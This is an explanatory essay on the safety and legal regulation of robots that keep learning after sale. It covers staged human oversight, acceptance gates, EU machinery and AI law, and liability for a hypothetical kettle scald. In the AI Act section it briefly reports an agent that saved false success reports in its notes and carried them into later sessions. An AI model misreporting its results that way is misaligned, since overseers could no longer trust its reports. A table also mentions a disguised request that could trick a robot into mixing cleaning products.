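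The risk has to be limited, so the assessment has to consider how likely harm is, how bad it could be, whether it can be undone, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. A robot that drops a plastic cup every day may be fine, but one that leaves pills within a child's reach once in ten years is not. With 10,000 such robots, that would happen about 1,000 times a year.

The risk also has to be justified to the people who bear it. A warehouse might accept a robot because it saves money, while its workers face all the danger and have no say. Van Lier and colleagues point out that people may put up with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative, and that this doesn't make its risks ethically acceptable.

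Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision. Climate change has made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children, so equipment that was once safe may need to be reassessed. This is the most important condition for a robot that keeps learning, because new skills can change the risk within days.

### Four stages from the laboratory to the home

Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in four stages, as a social experiment that people can change or stop.

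| Stage | Where it happens | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | With the developers | What the robot can and can't do, and whether its appearance gives the right impression |
| Context alignment | In a review by experts on the intended workplace | Where the robot may work, and in what role |
| Normative alignment | In an organisation, such as a museum, school or hospital | Which learned behaviours to allow and which to phase out |
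| Individual alignment | In private homes | How the robot can best help one person, within the limits set earlier |

People use a robot's appearance to predict what it will do. They may think a robot has noticed them because it has painted eyes. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks human, but its joints turn in ways human joints can't, so a bystander may misjudge where its arm will go. Developers can remove misleading features, limit the robot's movements or explain the difference.

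In the second stage, the experts list what could go wrong in the intended workplace. They can then approve the robot, reject it or send it back for more work. They can also have the workplace adapted to the robot, for instance by closing off a corridor, but van Lier and colleagues advise against this if people would do the job better.

In the third stage, the organisation gives the robot more freedom step by step while several people oversee it. This produces an "authorized envelope", the range of behaviours the robot may learn once it works in a home. For private use, van Lier and colleagues suggest rules like those for pets, with licences for some robots, insurance, and a team that can remove a malfunctioning machine.

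### Who sets the limits, and what enforces them?

Under the scheme, people such as the experts and the organisation's stakeholders make some of these decisions. But van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and what legislation would make companies follow them. Somebody also has to choose the experts, so the first obstacle they raised remains in a different form.

The scheme makes that obstacle smaller. The staff and visitors of one museum have to agree only on one robot's job in one building, and they can change their minds. The difficulty comes when the robot is moved into homes with the museum's limits still in place, because the people living there had no part in setting them. The museum has probably never considered pill cases, so its limits wouldn't mention them.

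Enforcement is a bigger gap. Van Lier and colleagues want the envelope to constrain the robot's learning, but they don't describe a mechanism. If the robot learns by writing programs, an acceptance gate could enforce part of the envelope. For example, if the envelope excludes medicine, protected software could reject every program containing a command to unlock the medicine cabinet. But the gate wouldn't stop an approved tidying program from picking up a pill case left on the table.

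A robot can also combine permitted skills in ways that nobody has approved. A care robot might have one approved skill for warming a heat pad and another for tucking a blanket around a resident. Used together, they could burn somebody who can't feel heat in their legs. Twenty skills can be arranged into 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 sequences of three, so no organisation could try them all on its premises. Limits on effects, such as a maximum temperature for anything the robot puts near a person, would cover many combinations.

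Learning that changes a model's weights is even harder to limit, because it doesn't produce a separate program that a gate could block. Engineers would have to test the whole retrained model for behaviours outside the envelope, and they might miss some.

### Dogs don't download new skills

Van Lier and colleagues support their scheme by comparing robots to animals, building on a 2021 book by Kate Darling. Dogs don't share their owners' values, but people live with them because dogs "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". An owner can anticipate much of what a dog will do from its body, its past behavior and learning, and what its surroundings allow, and can put up a fence or keep food off the counter. Van Lier and colleagues don't claim that robots are agents in the way animals are, only that people can use the same approach with robots.

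Comparing a robot to a dog works well for the limits set by its body and surroundings. A tabletop robot arm can't climb stairs, however much it learns. The comparison works much less well for past behavior. A dog that hasn't opened the garden gate in five years probably won't open it tonight, but a robot could receive a gate-opening program from another robot overnight and use it perfectly in the morning.

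Skills can even transfer between robots with different kinds of body. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that learning across bodies helps Gemini Robotics 1.5 learn skills faster. According to Parada, by July 2026 a smaller model that runs on the robot itself could adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A robot's own history is a poor guide to its behaviour if most of its skills come from elsewhere.

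Another difference comes from code. A program can do the same thing every day for a year, then run a branch it has never used before because somebody left a cup upside down, which the owner would have had no reason from experience to expect.

In some respects, though, robots are easier to manage than dogs. An owner can freeze a robot, test an identical copy or restore last week's software. Makers could also announce each new skill and hold it back until the household agrees, so that the owner's experience with the robot remains a reasonable guide to everything the update didn't affect.

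### Judgement inside a fence

Van Lier and colleagues want developers to align a robot as far as reasonably possible at every stage, and object only to treating this as sufficient. Google DeepMind doesn't treat it as sufficient either, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a layered design in which a model reasons about safety before acting and triggers separate low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when necessary. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

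Values and external limits also fail in different situations, which is a good reason to use both.

| Danger | The robot's own judgement | External limits |
|---|---|---|
| The arm swings towards somebody | Probably too slow | A runtime filter brakes the arm |
| The robot is about to put pills on a low shelf | May recognise the danger | Help only if somebody wrote a rule about medicine |
| A disguised request to mix two cleaning products | May refuse | A locked cupboard works even if the trick succeeds |
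| An update weakens the robot's judgement | May miss its own decline | An acceptance gate can reject the update |

The staged trials could improve the benchmarks too. ASIMOV took many of its examples from past injuries. An organisation that recorded a robot's near misses could turn them into new test questions before anybody got hurt, and these questions would cover skills that robots had recently learned.

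Researchers still dispute whether a better score is enough reason to give a robot more freedom. On van Lier and colleagues' account it isn't, because a score can't show who bears the remaining risk or whether they agreed to it. Google DeepMind is also cautious. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it currently tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A museum could therefore start the third stage with this model, but a hospital would have to keep it away from any job where a malfunction could foreseeably injure a patient.

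## What do law and safety standards require of a machine that keeps changing?

Product safety law determines whether a manufacturer may sell a robot. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a machine must identify the hazards, reduce them, document the result and declare that the design meets the legal requirements before putting the CE mark on the machine. For some riskier products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body has to examine the design first.

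Documents that describe a machine as it left the factory work well for a circular saw, which changes only through wear. For a learning robot, they may not cover a skill it has learned since, even if that skill could hurt somebody.

### The Machinery Regulation clause by clause

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has the most specific rules on machines that keep changing. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its term for learning is "self-evolving behaviour".

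| Subject | What the manufacturer has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Annex III, general principles) | Include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour | Hazards from learning that nobody foresaw |
| Task and movement space (section 1.2.1) | Design controls that keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" | How broadly the manufacturer may define the task |
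| Safety settings (1.2.1) | Prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules, even during learning, where this could be hazardous | How to tell in advance which changes could be |
| Records (1.2.1) | Enable recording of the decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep the data for one year | Decisions by all the other software |
| Correction (1.2.1) | Make it possible to correct the machine at all times | Who corrects it, and how quickly |
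| Software (1.1.9) | Identify and protect safety-critical software, and collect evidence of changes to installed software | Whether a change was a good one |
| Explanation (1.1.6) | Where relevant, have the machine tell operators what it is going to do and why | Whether the explanation is accurate |

Engineers can enforce the limit on movement space with a fixed boundary in protected software, like the one on RAX's robots. The limit on tasks is harder to apply because the manufacturer writes the definition. "Tighten the bolts on this gearbox" is narrow enough to check, whereas "help around the house" would let a robot learn almost anything without leaving its task. However, a manufacturer that chooses a broad definition must assess the risks of everything it covers.

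That assessment has to cover only what the manufacturer can foresee. This requirement is reasonable for a robot that learns to grip new kinds of parcel, but it does much less to control one whose learning is open-ended. Van Lier and colleagues expect general-purpose robots to be the hardest case, because what these robots learn will depend on tasks and places far beyond those their designers considered.

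The duty to keep records is also narrow. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. If the braking system were self-evolving, the Regulation would require a record of its decisions, but only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies. The clause gives the driver no right to see that record.

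The duty to keep the machine correctable doesn't specify whether "correct" means stopping it, retraining it or restoring old software. Other clauses require that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given a stop command. The machine also has to cut the power to its motors after a normal stop, which would make a humanoid fall. A humanoid's maker would have to rely on an exception that lets the power stay on if the control system monitors and maintains the stop.

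### Who checks the learned part?

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body if a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, as draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm.

Suppose two robot arms slow down when somebody comes near. The first detects people with a neural network that keeps learning after the sale, so a notified body has to examine the detector. The notified body assesses only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The second arm detects people with an ordinary laser scanner, and its learning software only chooses how to do the job, so its manufacturer can assess the arm without a notified body.

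This gives manufacturers a good reason to exclude learning from safety functions. The drawback is that no outsider has to look at the learned programs that decide which objects the arm picks up and where it carries them.

It also isn't always clear which components perform a safety function. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves to reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If a manufacturer's risk assessment depends on a learned planner to keep pills away from toddlers, the planner arguably performs a safety function and needs outside assessment.

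The Regulation also does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that learn after the sale, or it could also include a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze. Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term covers much more than many technologists would assume.

Official guidance on the EU Machinery Regulation is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission released four provisional chapters of its guide in November 2026, including one on protecting control systems from corruption. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, and the finished guide won't be legally binding.

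### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024 and sets stricter rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most for a system that goes on learning:

- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
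- Article 15 covers feedback loops. If a system keeps learning after the sale, its developer has to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The false success reports in *SEAR*, which an agent saved in its notes and carried into later sessions, show how an error can feed back in this way.
- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes don't count as substantial if the developer set them out in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

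If a developer declares that a gripper may adjust its force anywhere between 5 and 20 newtons, and tests that whole range, nobody has to assess the robot again when it learns to grip eggs with 6 newtons. This exemption from reassessment doesn't cover learning to use 30 newtons.

The main obligations for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

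The same amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a different list in the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, this spares manufacturers a second conformity assessment, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

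The Commission has to carry over rules on human oversight, feedback loops, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. It doesn't have to carry over Article 43, so whether a learned change to a robot requires a new assessment will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. That definition also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

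Ståhl and Romani object that the amendment leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until August 2028. Manufacturers may use AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. Their criticism is fair, but the Machinery Regulation's own clauses on learning start in January 2027. Lawmakers also postponed the AI Act's rules for products, so those rules would not have applied to robots until August 2028 even without the move. The bigger danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, because the AI Act's requirements would not then apply to robots by default.

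### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

Laws state goals, such as preventing hazardous situations, and technical standards describe how to meet them. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has officially cited, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Machinery Expert Group, as of April 2026 the Commission had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the new Regulation.

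The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the finished installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. The standard sets requirements for stops, limits on speed and force, and the reliability of the controls that enforce them. These requirements work for a learning robot as long as the limits stay fixed.

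ISO 10218 has no separate requirements for behaviour that a robot learns after installation. The installer assesses the tasks planned for the robot, so the assessment doesn't cover a new task that the robot gives itself, and the standard provides no test for the program the robot writes to do it. The standard also excludes consumer products, such as household robots.

ISO 25785-1 is a planned standard for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which include legged robots and wheeled ones that would tip over without their controls. It isn't finished, so it doesn't yet give manufacturers any requirements for learned behaviour. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

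Companies may sell humanoid robots for work outside safety cages before the standards are finished. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that humanoids would leave their cages within 18 months, while the rules for working without fences were nowhere near ready. On that schedule, the robots would be out by April 2028, about four months before the deadline for Europe's new AI requirements for machinery.

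### The United States and China

The United States has no general system for approving robots before sale. Its workplace safety agency relies on employers' general duty to prevent serious hazards and on voluntary standards, including an American version of ISO 10218. Companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. Neither approach requires a manufacturer to submit a new skill for review before a robot uses it.

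Since 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application. For example, a plan could let a rehabilitation robot adapt its movements within tested force limits. Article 43 of the AI Act takes a similar approach.

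China has relied heavily on guidelines and standards. In July 2024, a group of Shanghai organisations published governance guidelines for humanoid robots that call for risk warnings, emergency response systems and user training. These are general principles and not binding law. For learning robots outside medicine, the EU's Machinery Regulation is much more specific than the American rules or the Shanghai guidelines.

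### A home robot learns to use the kettle

Suppose a family in the EU buys a new home robot in February 2027. One night the robot practises with a kettle in simulation, and in the morning it makes tea. A week later, a child pulls at the robot's arm while it pours, and boiling water scalds the child.

The Machinery Regulation may not apply at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It is unclear whether a general-purpose robot counts as a household appliance the way a washing machine does. If it does, the clause on staying within a defined task doesn't protect this family. The clause also wouldn't protect guests at a hotel that bought the same model, because the exclusion depends on the use the manufacturer intended, not on who buys the robot.

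The family would still have some protection. The radio equipment directive has its own safety requirements, and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to risks that more specific laws don't cover. The regulation lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging whether the product is safe.

If the Machinery Regulation does apply, the answer depends largely on what the manufacturer wrote before the sale.

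| Description of the robot's task | Is making tea part of it? | Who should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| "Can learn to prepare hot drinks" | Yes | The manufacturer, by assessing the risk of scalding before the sale |
| "Tidies and does laundry; not for hot liquids" | No | The manufacturer, by designing controls that kept the robot away from the kettle |
| "Helps around the house" | Arguably | The manufacturer, by assessing everything this could include |

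In the second case, the manufacturer can't use the manual as a defence, because the Regulation requires a control system that keeps the robot within its task, and this one didn't. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots don't comply must correct, withdraw or recall them.

The rule on substantial modification is less helpful here than its name suggests, because a change counts only if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for certain new protective measures. One such measure is a protective device that requires changes to the safety controls. The robot's new pouring skill would probably qualify if it were safe only with a new sensor that detects children and stops the robot from lifting the kettle. The skill wouldn't qualify if a warning in the manual were enough.

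Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. The Regulation assigns these duties to a "natural or legal person", so a robot that modifies itself cannot take them on. The most sensible reading is that the duties stay with the company that designed the robot to learn. If hotel staff had taught the robot to use the kettle, the hotel might have legally become the manufacturer. A family that modifies its own robot for its own use is exempt from these duties.

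### A safety case that expects changes

Reassessing the whole robot after every new skill would be slow, but a safety case can show which parts need another look. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what such a case should contain for autonomous robots. The evidence should cover failures as well as normal operation, and show that people can intervene and that the safety system is independent of the AI. The case should also state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

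Explicit assumptions are particularly useful for a robot that learns, because an engineer can compare each new skill with them. The table shows this comparison for the kettle.

| Claim | Assumption | Does it survive the kettle? |
|---|---|---|
| The arm brakes before it hurts anybody | The arm carries nothing that can spill | No, because the water keeps moving when the arm stops |
| Stopping the robot makes it safe | The robot can freeze in any position | No, because it might freeze while pouring |
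| Learning can't raise the speed limit | The limit runs on a computer that the learning software can't change | Yes |

The manufacturer would have to repeat the work on the first two claims but not the third. It can tell which claims to recheck only if somebody wrote down the assumptions behind them. An assumption such as "the arm carries nothing that can spill" is easy to overlook when the robot only folds towels.

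The manufacturer could also get the evidence before the sale, as Article 43 and the American plans envisage, but that takes a lot of testing. Suppose the manufacturer wants to allow ten types of kettle and keep serious spills below 1 in 1,000 pours for each. By the $3/n$ rule, it needs about 3,000 pours per type without a serious spill, or 30,000 in all. At two minutes per pour, one robot would have to pour continuously for about six weeks.

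### Who pays for the scald?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would probably cover this robot. The family has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. A court deciding whether the robot was defective has to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.

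A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This could protect the maker of a robot that causes harm using a skill it learned after the sale, such as using a kettle. However, the directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send the robot updates generally has that control. The directive's preamble adds that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

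The manufacturer may not be the only one liable. If the kettle skill came from another company, that company could be liable as the maker of defective software. An owner who ignored a clear warning, for instance by letting the robot pour near children, might also be liable under national negligence law.

The same accident could lead to a different legal result elsewhere. In the United States, state law governs most product liability, and courts usually ask whether the product was defective when it was sold. China's Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, lets a producer escape liability if the defect didn't exist when the product entered circulation. In both countries, the family's best argument would probably be that the robot was defective from the start because its design let it teach itself to handle boiling water without any check.

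Even in Europe, the family could have trouble getting evidence. It generally has three years to bring a claim, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to keep data on safety decisions for only one year. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, but the court cannot recover data that the manufacturer lawfully deleted. The family should therefore ask the manufacturer in writing, soon after the accident, to preserve the robot's logs and the version of the kettle program it was running.
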